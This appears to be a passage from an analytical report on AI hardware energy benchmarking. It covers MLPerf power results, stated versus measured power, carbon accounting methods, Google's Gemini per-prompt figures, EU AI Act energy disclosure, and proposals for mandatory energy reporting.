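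The threshold is also an average, so some users must have had slower replies. MLCommons warns in its Endpoints principles that "measuring averages ignores reality". Dividing total throughput by concurrency, as in the June checks, gives about 40 tokens per second per user for Vera Rubin and 46 for the GB300, so neither point would meet NVIDIA's condition by that measure. The difference presumably comes from how NVIDIA averages over requests.

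### Publication dates and review

Sources disagree about when v1.0 was first published, but the best-supported date is 9 November. NVIDIA's footnote gives that date for both the publication and its own retrieval of the results. Koparkar, writing on 16 November, describes NVIDIA's MLPerf results as released that day, but this may refer only to Training v6.1. Nexithon Technologies gives 23 November, but NVIDIA had already quoted the results a week earlier. MLCommons may have held a more formal launch on the 23rd.

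NVIDIA still labels the Vera Rubin result provisional in its posts, and it seems no one had announced by early December that it had passed review. The curve may also change because MLCommons lets a company add points later as its software improves.

Only a large error found in review would overturn the general conclusion, but a reduction of about 10% in Vera Rubin's throughput would make the claim of "over 10x" false.

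### What stated power can and cannot show

The case for stated power is strongest where electricity supply limits what a site can install. An operator has to reserve enough power for each system's peak, whatever the system draws on an average day. Suppose a site has one megawatt for computing and could buy systems of exactly the sizes in the Kimi K3 test:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fit | 9 | 16 |
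| GPUs | 288 | 768 |
| Concurrent requests | 9,216 | 768 |
| Tokens per second | 373,000 | 35,400 |

Average power from a meter would not answer this planning question, because a site that reserved only the average would run short of power at the peaks. Stated power also needs no analyser or second run, so every submitter could provide it, including cloud companies that cannot put meters on their servers.

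It can also serve as an upper limit on energy use. If a system cannot draw more than its stated power, then:

energy per token ≤ stated power ÷ tokens per second

For Kimi K3 the limit is 2.4 joules per token on Vera Rubin and 27 on the GB300. The actual figures would be lower by an unknown amount, and probably not by the same proportion, since the GB300's chips, with so few requests each, probably spent more of their time waiting for memory. If Vera Rubin drew 80% of its stated power and the GB300 drew 50%, the elevenfold advantage would fall to:

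11.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7

Vera Rubin would almost certainly still use less energy per token. If Vera Rubin ran at full power, the GB300 would have to draw only 9% of its stated power to match it, which is implausibly low for a rack doing any work.

Stated power is least informative about a lightly loaded service. If the figure stays the same along the whole curve, dividing by it only changes the units of the vertical axis. Between Nexithon's two Vera Rubin points, throughput falls 61-fold, so throughput per stated kilowatt would also fall 61-fold. But a lightly loaded machine draws less power. If it drew 90% of its stated power at the busy point and 40% at the quiet one, energy per token would rise about 27-fold:

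61 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 27

The choice of figure also affects what engineers have an incentive to improve. A score based on stated power can reward a lower power limit. Dell's power cap, for example, raised output per watt by about 24% when calculated from the GPU limit, but by 19% when measured for the whole server. If engineers instead wrote software that used less electricity under the same limit, or let idle chips sleep, only a score based on measured energy would show the saving.

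A declared number is also easier to understate than a measured one, and a submitter that understated its power by 10% would raise its apparent efficiency by 11%. MLCommons could guard against this by requiring submitters to enforce the stated limit and to log the system's peak power during the run. Built-in sensors would probably be accurate enough to catch a serious understatement, though not to rank systems a few per cent apart.

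Even a site with a fixed power supply has reasons to care how much energy it uses. Two days after NVIDIA's Endpoints announcement, the company's *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026) argued that supercomputing centres with a fixed power budget need to turn every joule into useful work. The same applies to a language-model service, which pays for the electricity it uses as well as the capacity it reserves. In the Nutanix interview, Kanter acknowledged that MLCommons had not found a rigorous way to represent total cost of ownership, partly because electricity prices vary by location. Buyers could apply their own local price to measured energy, whereas stated power only lets them work out the most they might have to pay.

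## From energy to carbon: what a carbon figure would need

A full carbon figure adds embodied emissions to the emissions from running the system:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions

An MLPerf power result supplies only the first input. (Stated power, as in Endpoints, would give only an upper limit on it.) The other inputs usually come from different organisations:

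| Input | Who usually holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | The submitter, if it metered the run | The measurement boundary may leave out storage and idle machines |
| PUE | The data centre's operator | It is an average for the whole site |
| Carbon intensity | Public agencies for the grid, the electricity buyer for its own contracts | The answer depends on the accounting method |
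| Embodied emissions | Chip makers, server makers and builders | Studies count different parts and assume different working lives |

### One run at two sites

Suppose a training run draws 500 kilowatts, about as much as the largest metered MLPerf submissions, for ten minutes:

500 × 10 ÷ 60 = 83.3 kilowatt-hours

The first site matches the default settings of the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the emissions of language models. The site has a PUE of 1.45, the dashboard's average for American data centres, and burns gas on site, emitting 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. The second site has a PUE of 1.1 and uses electricity with emissions of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour.

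gas-powered site: 83.3 × 1.45 × 0.640 ≈ 77 kilograms

low-carbon site: 83.3 × 1.1 × 0.050 ≈ 4.6 kilograms

The same machine doing the same job in the same time emits 17 times as much at the first site. Carbon intensity accounts for a factor of 12.8 and PUE for a factor of 1.3. A carbon ranking could therefore rank locations instead of machines. A machine that needed ten times as much energy for the job would emit 46 kilograms at the low-carbon site, which is still less than the more efficient machine would emit at the gas-powered one.

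Real differences can be larger. Electricity emits about 840 grams per kilowatt-hour in West Virginia and 80 in Seattle, according to a post by David Patterson, a computer architect at Google, for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. He also lists 760 grams for Bełchatów in Poland and 10 for Oslo.

Some submissions run at more than one site. Dell and MangoBoost's entry in Inference v6.0 ran in the United States and Korea at once, so it would need a separate carbon calculation for each site.

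### Which carbon intensity to use

Companies report the emissions from their electricity in two standard ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys, even if that electricity never reaches its data centres. Google and some other companies favour a stricter version, hourly matching, which counts a clean purchase only if the power is generated on the same local grid and in the same hour as the company uses it.

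Patterson gives Google's 2023 average under each method. The last column applies it to the invented run at a PUE of 1.1:

| Method | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Emissions of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 33.5 kg |
| Hourly matching | 212 | 19.4 kg |
| Market-based | 135 | 12.4 kg |

The market-based method is the easiest to abuse. Each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity creates one certificate, and a company can buy the certificate without buying the electricity. The rules treat the United States and Canada as a single market and match purchases over a whole year, so a certificate from a Canadian wind farm can offset coal power used in West Virginia months later. One certificate would cover eight runs like the invented example, even at a PUE of 1.45. If MLPerf let submitters assign certificates to particular runs, a company on a coal-heavy grid could buy one certificate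 and report zero emissions from electricity.

The effect on company accounts is already large. Patterson's table shows Microsoft's 2023 emissions as 8.1 billion kilograms by the location-based method and 0.4 billion by the market-based one. Certificates bought separately from electricity covered 53% of the company's energy. The comparison favors Google, Patterson's employer, which bought none of these certificates. However, the emissions figures come from the companies' own reports, and Patterson notes that Microsoft has since said it will stop buying such certificates.

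For a benchmark, the location-based figure seems the safest of the three because a reviewer can look it up. Its drawback is that it ignores genuine investment in clean power.

Hourly data on the grid's carbon intensity would describe a real service's emissions more accurately than a yearly average. But with hourly data, a submitter could lower the carbon figure for a ten-minute benchmark run by waiting for a windy night. A yearly average would prevent this, because the figure would not depend on when the run took place.

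Another weakness of yearly averages is that they describe all the power stations on a grid, whereas an extra job affects only those that respond to extra demand. On a grid that runs mostly on hydropower, the average carbon intensity is low, but extra demand may mean burning more gas or exporting less hydropower to a neighbour. The marginal intensity estimates this effect, so it is the better guide to how an additional data centre would change emissions. It has to be modelled, because no meter records which power station responded.

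The Swedish hosting company Berget AI uses average intensity in its method for calculating emissions per request. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) warns that marginal rates, which the company planned to add, may significantly change the results for Sweden. The averages are also uncertain. On the day of publication, Berget AI corrected its grid data, which raised the figure for a request in Ireland from 1.2 grams to 1.6 and lowered the one for Texas from 3.9 to 3.2.

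### Spreading hardware emissions over a working life

The usual way to charge a run for its hardware is by time:

share of embodied emissions = total embodied emissions × run time ÷ working life

For years nobody outside the chip industry had good data for the total, and researchers used stand-ins such as 150 kilograms per accelerator, based on consumer electronics. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first manufacturing figures for AI accelerators, covering five of Google's TPUs. Its figure for the TPU v5p is 1,101 kilograms per chip. Making and transporting the chip and its tray accounts for 585 of that, the chip's share of the host computer for 299 and its share of the building for 218. The figure excludes racks, network equipment and storage.

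Running the chip over an assumed six-year life emits another 4,288 kilograms by the market-based method or 11,532 by the location-based method. Embodied emissions are therefore either 20% or 9% of the total, depending only on how Google accounts for its electricity.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a French study, reached a much lower figure for different hardware. It covers Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with 1,456 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The study assigns 164 kilograms to each GPU and 1,400 to each four-GPU server, or 514 kilograms per GPU, spread over ten years. The 164-kilogram figure comes from NVIDIA's own product footprint, which the paper describes as only partial.

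| | Kilograms per accelerator | Working life | Grams per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 1,101 | 6 years | 20.9 |
| H100 in Jean Zay | 514 | 10 years | 5.9 |

Unlike the French figure, Google's includes part of the building, but removing that would lower it only to 16.8 grams. Much of the remaining difference comes from how long the hardware is assumed to last. If the H100 were assumed to last six years instead of ten, its figure would be 9.8 grams.

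Going by SMC's measurements, a 500-kilowatt run would need about 600 GPUs, so ten minutes would take 100 GPU-hours. The hardware would add 2.1 kilograms to the run's emissions at Google's rate, or 0.6 kilograms at the French rate. Its share of the total would be less than 3% at the gas-powered site with either rate, and between 11% and 31% at the low-carbon site.

Berget AI's estimates show the same pattern. A typical request to Kimi K3 emits 0.38 grams in Sweden, 89% of it from making the hardware. In Texas it emits 3.2 grams, 90% of it from electricity. Berget AI assumes that making a new data-centre GPU emits about 1,000 kilograms, and it counts zero for a refurbished one. Where electricity is clean, a carbon figure therefore depends mostly on hardware manufacturing, the input with the poorest data.

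Hardware can also change which of two systems is better. In Dell's test of power caps, five capped servers did the work of four uncapped ones on 15% less power. If an uncapped server draws 6 kilowatts, the saving is 3.6 kilowatts, but it requires a fifth server with eight more GPUs. At Google's rate per accelerator, that server adds 167 grams an hour:

break-even carbon intensity = 167 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 46 grams per kilowatt-hour

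The cap reduces emissions if the electricity is dirtier than the break-even point but increases them if it is cleaner, at least for a company that has to buy the extra server. With the French figures, the break-even point falls to 13 grams, still above Berget AI's figure of 8 for the Swedish grid.

### What MLPerf could publish

The simplest solution is to publish energy and let readers convert it to carbon. Reviewers can check energy logs, and buyers care about emissions at their own site, not at the vendor's laboratory. A buyer in Texas can multiply the energy result by the carbon intensity of Texas electricity. However, an energy figure leaves out emissions from making the hardware, and many readers would probably never do the calculation.

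MLCommons could instead convert every result at one reference intensity. At the world average of about 470 grams that Berget AI uses, the invented run would emit 39 kilograms wherever it took place, before PUE. This removes the effect of location, but it leaves the ranking unchanged because every energy result is multiplied by the same number. Readers might also mistake the figure for the run's actual emissions. Adding embodied emissions would make the result more informative, but which system wins could then depend on the reference intensity, as it would in the power-cap example.

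Publishing both energy and a carbon figure for the actual site looks like the best choice, provided that only energy is used for ranking. With the carbon figure, companies would get credit for choosing a clean grid. It should be location-based and published with the PUE, carbon intensity, embodied emissions and working life used to calculate it, so that readers can substitute their own values. Under MLCommons' advertising rules, a number calculated from a verified result already counts as unverified, and that would be the right label for the carbon figure.

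SMC set a precedent for this separation by publishing its unverified data-centre estimate beside its reviewed energy results. It said it hoped future MLPerf rounds would cover data-centre power.

### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

The most detailed carbon account of a working AI service comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded power at the supplies of the machines that served the Gemini assistant in May 2025 and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They give figures for the median text prompt across the whole fleet and for the most efficient tenth of data centres:

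| Part | Whole fleet, watt-hours | Most efficient tenth, watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Main processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The full account comes to 0.24 watt-hours, compared with 0.10 for a narrower one that counts only the accelerators in the most efficient data centres. Elsworth and colleagues chose the narrower boundary to imitate earlier benchmarks, which usually measured only active chips.

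MLPerf's wall measurement falls between the two. It includes the main processor and memory, but it covers only a busy machine, leaving out reserve capacity and the building's own energy use. The nearest equivalent in the table is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 watt-hours, or 58% of the full figure. Multiplying an MLPerf result by PUE would recover little of the difference, because most of the difference comes from reserve machines and from ordinary data centres being less efficient than the best ones.

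For carbon, Google used its market-based intensity for 2024, which was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and added 0.010 grams, mostly for hardware:

market-based: 0.24 × 0.094 + 0.010 ≈ 0.033 grams

Google's location-based intensity that year was 345 grams:

location-based: 0.24 × 0.345 + 0.010 ≈ 0.093 grams

Google reported only the first result per prompt, but it published both intensities, so readers can calculate the second. At the CLEER dashboard's default PUE and carbon intensity, emissions from electricity alone would be about 0.20 grams for the same prompt.

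Google also reported that emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. Most of this came from a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt, to which better models contributed a factor of 23. Cleaner electricity, as measured by the market-based method, contributed another factor of 1.4.

These measurements are useful, but outsiders can't repeat them. They are also for a median prompt. The small number of long requests that use far more energy have little effect on the median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give Google's total.

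Training is left out as well. Including it would mean dividing training emissions by the number of requests a model answers in its lifetime, which nobody knows in advance. According to *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon, the choice of method can change the figure per request by a factor of ten. MLPerf Training avoids this problem because its result is for the training run itself.

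### Ratings that compare models

MLPerf's closed division compares machines running the same model, while several other projects compare models running on the same hardware. AI Energy Score, for example, runs open models on NVIDIA H100s and gives each a star rating. According to Hugging Face, which hosts the project, the stars compare a model only with others on the same task and in the same edition of the leaderboard. A model could therefore lose stars when more efficient models appear, even if its own energy use has not changed.

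AI Energy Score processes one request at a time and counts mainly the GPU's energy. The suggested adjustments are to add 30% for the rest of the server and to use a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. ML.ENERGY, another benchmark of open models, also measures GPU energy but batches requests as a real service would. Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B differed about sixfold, at 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. MLPerf's fixed scenarios would prevent much of this disagreement.

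None of these projects can put a meter on a closed model such as GPT or Claude. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER in September 2026 to estimate it from outside:

1. The researchers measured more than 20 open models on known hardware, with different batch sizes and ways of splitting the model across chips.
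2. They matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar.
3. They used the power measurements for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
4. They applied the estimate to standard chat and agent sessions, with the same number of tokens for every model.

The carbon figures also account for host servers, idle capacity, PUE and embodied emissions. Users can change the PUE and carbon intensity, and MLPerf readers would need to do roughly the same.

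Sustainable AI Group found that the choice of model could change the energy used for a task more than 30-fold. In about one comparison in five, the cheaper model used more energy, so price is not a reliable substitute for measuring energy.

The matching step is the weakest. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model replies slowly because it is large or because its provider serves many users in one batch, which saves energy. They also have no tool for measuring a TPU's energy directly, so CLEER uses a separate method for Gemini, based on Google's published figure. Agreement between CLEER's estimates and that figure is therefore not independent confirmation. The comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens, so it leaves out the extra energy a model uses when it writes needlessly long answers.

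Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs the group and helped to create AI Energy Score, told Heatmap News that providers who disagree should "prove it with some actual data". MLPerf could help with part of this by publishing metered results for open models on named hardware, which would be an independent check on the measurements that CLEER starts from.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex XI* (2024), this documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The energy provision does not mention carbon.

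A code of practice explains how to comply. In its *Model Documentation Form*, providers enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe how they measured or estimated it. For inference, they report the amount of computation on a benchmark task, not the energy. Regulators see the energy figure only if the EU's AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. The form does not entitle the public or companies that build products on the model to see it.

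Providers may also write "N/A" if a cloud or hardware company has not given them the information they need for an estimate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's ombudsman that this exemption contradicts the Act. His objection is strong because the same form requires providers to report how many days of work their accelerators did, which is usually enough for a rough estimate.

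The Commission held that it could judge the code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The inquiry ended in October 2026 with an encouragement to the Commission rather than an order, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

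The rules may become more specific. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission study of how to measure energy in training and inference, which could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. Holt (2026) reported in September, in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*, that the EU has separately proposed a sustainability label for data centres. The data centre label could make PUE easier to check.

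An MLPerf result would not satisfy the current duty, which applies to the full training of a provider's own model. MLPerf measures a standard model, often over a short stretch of training. SMC's largest metered job used less than half a megawatt-hour, while the form's example of an energy entry is 100 megawatt-hours.

An MLPerf power result could still support an estimate. The form's example of computing time includes 200,000 days of work by H100s, or 4.8 million GPU-hours. SMC's Llama 2 runs drew between 0.72 and 0.87 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the server and the estimate for switches:

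4.8 million × 0.72 ≈ 3,500 megawatt-hours

4.8 million × 0.87 ≈ 4,200 megawatt-hours

Air-cooled servers would probably use more, and a long training run might load the chips differently. But the range is narrow enough to be useful, and a provider could calculate it from only the hardware type and the hours on its cloud bill.

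## Why few submitters report energy, and whether they should have to

MLPerf power results are less common now than when MLCommons introduced them. In Inference v1.0, in 2021, about 43% of results included a power measurement. In v5.1, in 2025, only two of the 27 submitters measured power. The number of submitters kept growing and reached a record 30 in v6.1.

### The record by round

MLCommons has announced power figures in two units, results and submissions. A result is one system's score on one test in one scenario, and a company's submission can contain many results. Qualcomm's v1.1 submission had 82, of which 36 were power results, according to AIwire's *Nvidia GPUs Stay in Lead In Latest MLPerf Inference Results* (2021). The v5.1 figure below counts submissions, so it can't be compared directly with the others, which count results. The v4.1 figures come from MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference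 v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations*.

| Inference round | Submitters | Performance results | Power | Power results ÷ performance results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 (2021) | 17 | 1,994 | 862 results | 43% | MLCommons |
| v1.1 (2021) | 21 | Over 1,700 | About 370 results | 22% | Dell Technologies |
| v2.0 (2022) | At least 19 | Over 3,900 | 2,200 results | 56% | Business Wire |
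| v2.1 (2022) | – | Nearly 5,300 | 2,400 results | 45% | insideHPC |
| v3.0 (2023) | 25 | Over 6,700 | Over 2,400 results | 36% | AIwire |
| v4.1 (2024) | 22 | 964 | 31 results, from three systems | 3% | MLCommons |
| v5.1 (2025) | 27 | – | Two submissions | – | insideHPC |
| v6.1 (2026) | 30 | – | No energy figures in the announcement | – | Digital Matters |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The v1.1 power count is calculated from MLCommons' later statement that v2.0 had six times as many. The v1.0 announcement gives 862 in its headline and 864 in its text. The v3.0 announcement reported 50% more power results, although its count was about the same as the previous round's. The table leaves out v3.1, v4.0, v5.0 and v6.0, so it doesn't show exactly when the drop happened.

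A single company can also greatly affect the number of results. Cutress reports that in v1.0 the benchmarking company Krai supplied over half of all results and most of those that included power measurements. It had automated the tests and ran them on cheap devices such as the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

The number of companies that measure power is a better guide, and it fell too. In v3.0, nearly half of the 25 submitters measured power. In v4.1, the power results came from only three systems, so at most three of the 22 submitters measured it. In v5.1, only two did, Lenovo for a datacenter system and GATEOverflow for an edge system. Krai also entered v5.1 but didn't submit power results.

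Training never had a comparable peak. SMC was the only submitter to report energy in v4.0, and Lenovo was the only one in v5.0. Dell's first measurements came between those rounds. For the November 2026 results, Koparkar advertises NVIDIA's speed in Training and its throughput per watt only in Endpoints, where the power figure probably doesn't come from a meter. Even MLCommons' guide to the Training results describes the power columns in terms of offline, server and stream scenarios, which exist only in Inference.

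### What measuring costs a submitter

The obstacles to measuring power are well documented, but how much each one weighs in a company's decision is mostly inference.

Measuring power on a single server seems to take little extra money or testing time. The analyser costs about $3,000, and the extra ranging run doubles the testing time. A company that enters five tests in three scenarios each has 15 runs to measure, so at ten minutes a run, the ranging runs add two and a half hours. These requirements would hardly deter a company that sells eight-GPU servers, and Krai measured power on devices that cost far less than the analyser. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to license the software, set up the second computer and answer reviewers' questions about the logs.

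Racks and clusters are harder to measure. The wall method suits a server with an ordinary plug, but many leading entries are now racks of 72 GPUs or groups of racks. Measuring those requires access to the building's power equipment, and cloud providers may not want rivals to learn how their networks are laid out. These obstacles may explain part of the decline since 2023, but not why companies with single servers stopped measuring.

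### Who gains from publishing

Several of the companies that measured power advertised their hardware as efficient. Qualcomm (2021) told customers that "every joule spent impacts your bottom line" when it announced its v1.0 results. After v1.1 it claimed up to 197 inferences per second per watt for a server with eight of its cards, and called this kind of measure the most important one emerging for buyers. Untether AI, a start-up new to the benchmark, submitted both speed and power results in v4.1. Qualcomm did not submit to v4.1 or v5.1.

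A company with average efficiency has much less to gain from reporting power. If it leaves power out, MLCommons still publishes its speed, and the company loses only the right to advertise performance per watt. Endpoints has made that loss smaller, since a company can now advertise throughput per kilowatt of stated power.

Having to tune twice also deters submitters. Speed and power must come from the same run, so a submitter that wants a good figure for each needs two separately tuned entries. Dell Technologies' *Overview of MLPerf™ Inference v2.0 Results on Dell Servers* (2022) lists such entries in four categories, datacenter and edge, each with and without power. A company that tunes only once will usually tune for speed, and the same run would give it a poor efficiency figure. On Dell's H100 server, the most efficient setting was 20% slower than the fastest.

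Companies also have less reason to report energy when few others do. If most published it, buyers might suspect that a company without a figure had something to hide, which would give average performers a reason to publish. When 25 of 27 submitters leave it out, buyers can't infer anything from a missing figure. A company that does measure may have no rival's energy result to beat, as Lenovo found in Training v5.0.

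MLCommons could change these incentives in at least three ways. The proposals below are sketches based largely on rules that MLPerf or the Green500 already uses.

### Proposal 1: measured energy for every closed result

Under this rule, reviewers would reject any closed-division result without a power log from the run that produced the speed figure. If the log could come from a different run, a company could enter a fast system for the speed table and a power-capped one for the energy table, and nobody would learn how much energy the fast system used.

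Submitters would bear the cost. At $3,000 each, one analyser for each of the 30 organisations in v6.1 would cost $90,000 in total, though large servers may need more than one. The burden would be heaviest for small entrants and for anyone renting a machine in someone else's building. The v5.1 round included the University of Florida and an individual, Amitash Nanda, and a $3,000 expense might keep such entrants out. MLCommons could keep a few analysers to lend.

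A company could game the rule by testing several identical servers and submitting the one that draws the least power. Reviewers already check the logs and power settings, and they could also ask for a repeat on a second server. A company could also move work to storage or cooling equipment that the meter doesn't cover. Or it could avoid the rule by entering Endpoints instead, and reviewers could do nothing about that unless Endpoints adopted the same rule.

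The bigger problem is that nobody has shown how to measure the energy use of a 10,000-GPU cluster to within 1%. A uniform rule would either exclude the largest systems or let them report readings from less accurate sensors under the same label as readings from a calibrated meter.

### Proposal 2: accuracy tiers by system size

The alternative is to require energy from everyone but let the method vary with the size of the system, and to print the tier beside the result. One version might be:

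| System | Method | Largest error | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | Analyser at the wall | 1% | Not applicable |
| Several servers, up to 500 kW | Built-in sensors on every server, checked against analysers on a random sample | 2% | Measured, or a standard formula |
| Above 500 kW | Built-in sensors on every server | 5% | Worst-case estimate |

MLPerf has experience with training power only up to roughly the 500-kilowatt line. Most of the burden would fall on cluster operators in the middle tier. Measuring a sample of 15 servers would require about $45,000 of analysers and the interruption of 15 power feeds.

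The obvious way to game this is to add a second server to escape the strictest tier, or to use sensors known to read low. MLCommons could discourage both by publishing the top of the error range instead of the reading itself:

published energy = measured energy × (1 + largest error)

A measurement of 100 kilowatt-hours would then appear as 101 in the first tier and 105 in the third, so a company that chose the weaker method would get a worse figure. MLCommons could name the servers to be sampled only after the submitter had fixed its configuration, much as it holds back the load generator's random seeds. A reviewer would then compare the analyser readings with the sensor logs for the same servers.

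This version seems the most workable of the three for comparing systems, but also the most complicated. Readers would have to remember that a 4% lead means little in the third tier, and cloud providers would still have to agree to account for their networks in some way.

### Proposal 3: stated power for everyone, measurement optional

Under this option, each submitter would state the most power its system can draw and explain where the number came from, while measuring energy would be optional. NVIDIA already seems to do this in its Endpoints results, and this option would extend the practice to every suite. It would take submitters almost no effort, and even a company renting a machine could probably get the figure from its provider.

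Readers would pay instead, in accuracy. SMC's servers drew 6.74 kilowatts each when one trained alone but only 4.75 when 64 trained together. If SMC had stated 6.74 kilowatts per server for both runs, the energy for the large one would have come out as:

stated: 64 × 6.74 × 2.10 ÷ 60 ≈ 15.1 kilowatt-hours

measured: 64 × 4.75 × 2.10 ÷ 60 ≈ 10.6 kilowatt-hours

The stated figure is 42% too high before counting the switches. An error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two competing systems.

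Understating the limit would be the simplest way to cheat. Reviewers could catch a large understatement by checking the power limit in the system's configuration and requiring a sensor log whose peak stays below it. A subtler danger is that companies would treat the stated figure as good enough and stop measuring. To prevent this, MLCommons would have to allow "per watt" claims in advertisements only for metered results, in Endpoints as well as in the older suites.

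### The case for a requirement

People who work on MLPerf Power have argued for years that the industry needs far more energy measurements. "We cannot improve what we do not measure," Arun Tejusve Raghunath Rajan of Meta, a co-chair of the working group, said in MLCommons' 2025 account of the method. Rajan credits MLPerf with more than six years of gains in speed and wants it to do the same for energy. When the first power results came out, Klaus-Dieter Lange of SPEC looked forward to "widespread adoption". ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, also praised MLCommons for adding power figures.

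None of these statements is a call for mandatory energy reporting. But after more than five years, voluntary reporting has not produced the data its supporters say they need. Tschand wants about ten times the roughly 1,800 measurements in the 2025 collection. At v4.1's rate of 31 results a round, with two rounds a year, collecting that many would take more than 250 years.

The other weakness is selection bias, which more voluntary results would not necessarily fix. If companies publish energy figures mainly when they expect them to look good, the published results make the industry look more efficient than it is, and buyers cannot correct for the missing systems. Only a rule that requires every submitter to report energy would solve this.

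Speed rankings also reward companies for using more power. *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, lists a higher power limit among the reasons for the GB300's lead over the GB200. Buyers may well be happy to pay for the extra electricity, but they can't tell from a table of training times how much it would cost.

The EU requires model providers to document their energy use, which gives some official support to the principle of reporting it, but the rule does not require chip makers to measure the energy used in a benchmark run.

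### The case for keeping it optional

MLCommons has kept reporting power optional in Inference since v1.0, and although few submitters do so, its public response has been to encourage more. In the v5.1 announcement, David Kanter commended the two power submitters and invited others to follow, as insideHPC reported. MLCommons' *Power* lists the working group's deliverables as measurement techniques, approved analysers, result formats and plans for further suites, but doesn't include a requirement to report power.

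The best argument for this caution is that companies can stay away. The Next Platform complained in 2022 that many chip makers skip rounds or never enter, and that this had been a problem for MLPerf since its first results. Kim reported that Google kept its current TPU out of v6.0 even without an energy rule. Cutress, replying to a reader in 2021, wrote that makers of specialised AI chips often saw little point in submitting because their customers used different models. Another reader suspected that these companies were afraid of losing. If either explanation is right, an energy rule would give hesitant companies one more reason not to enter, and buyers would lose a speed result and still have no energy result.

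Compulsory measurements might also be poor. Lenovo chose to measure, yet the widely reported figure for its training run was probably wrong by a factor of 1,000. Companies that measured only because they had to might take less care, and reviewers would have many more logs to read in the same four weeks. Preview systems pose a separate problem because their power management may not be finished.

Requiring energy results could reduce participation, and that concern is serious but easy to overstate. MLPerf already makes submitters do a separate accuracy run, pass compliance tests, publish their code and let rivals inspect it, and the number of Inference submitters has still grown from 17 to 30. Another ten-minute run is unlikely to drive many of them away. Companies might leave to avoid publishing an embarrassing energy figure, but nobody knows how many would.

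MLCommons could find out through a small trial that requires energy for a single test. Llama 2 70B in the offline scenario is the obvious choice, because 24 of the 27 submitters in v5.1 entered a Llama 2 70B test. Single servers would use an analyser, and larger systems would follow the tier rules. If most submitters stayed, one round would produce perhaps 20 comparable energy results, and MLCommons could extend the rule to other tests. If many moved to other tests to avoid measuring energy, that would be some evidence for the objection, and stated power would be the more realistic choice. Getting the trial approved would be difficult. MLPerf's submitters write its rules together, and the power group's chairs have come from Intel, Meta and NVIDIA, so the decision would rest largely with companies whose own products or data centres the results would describe.
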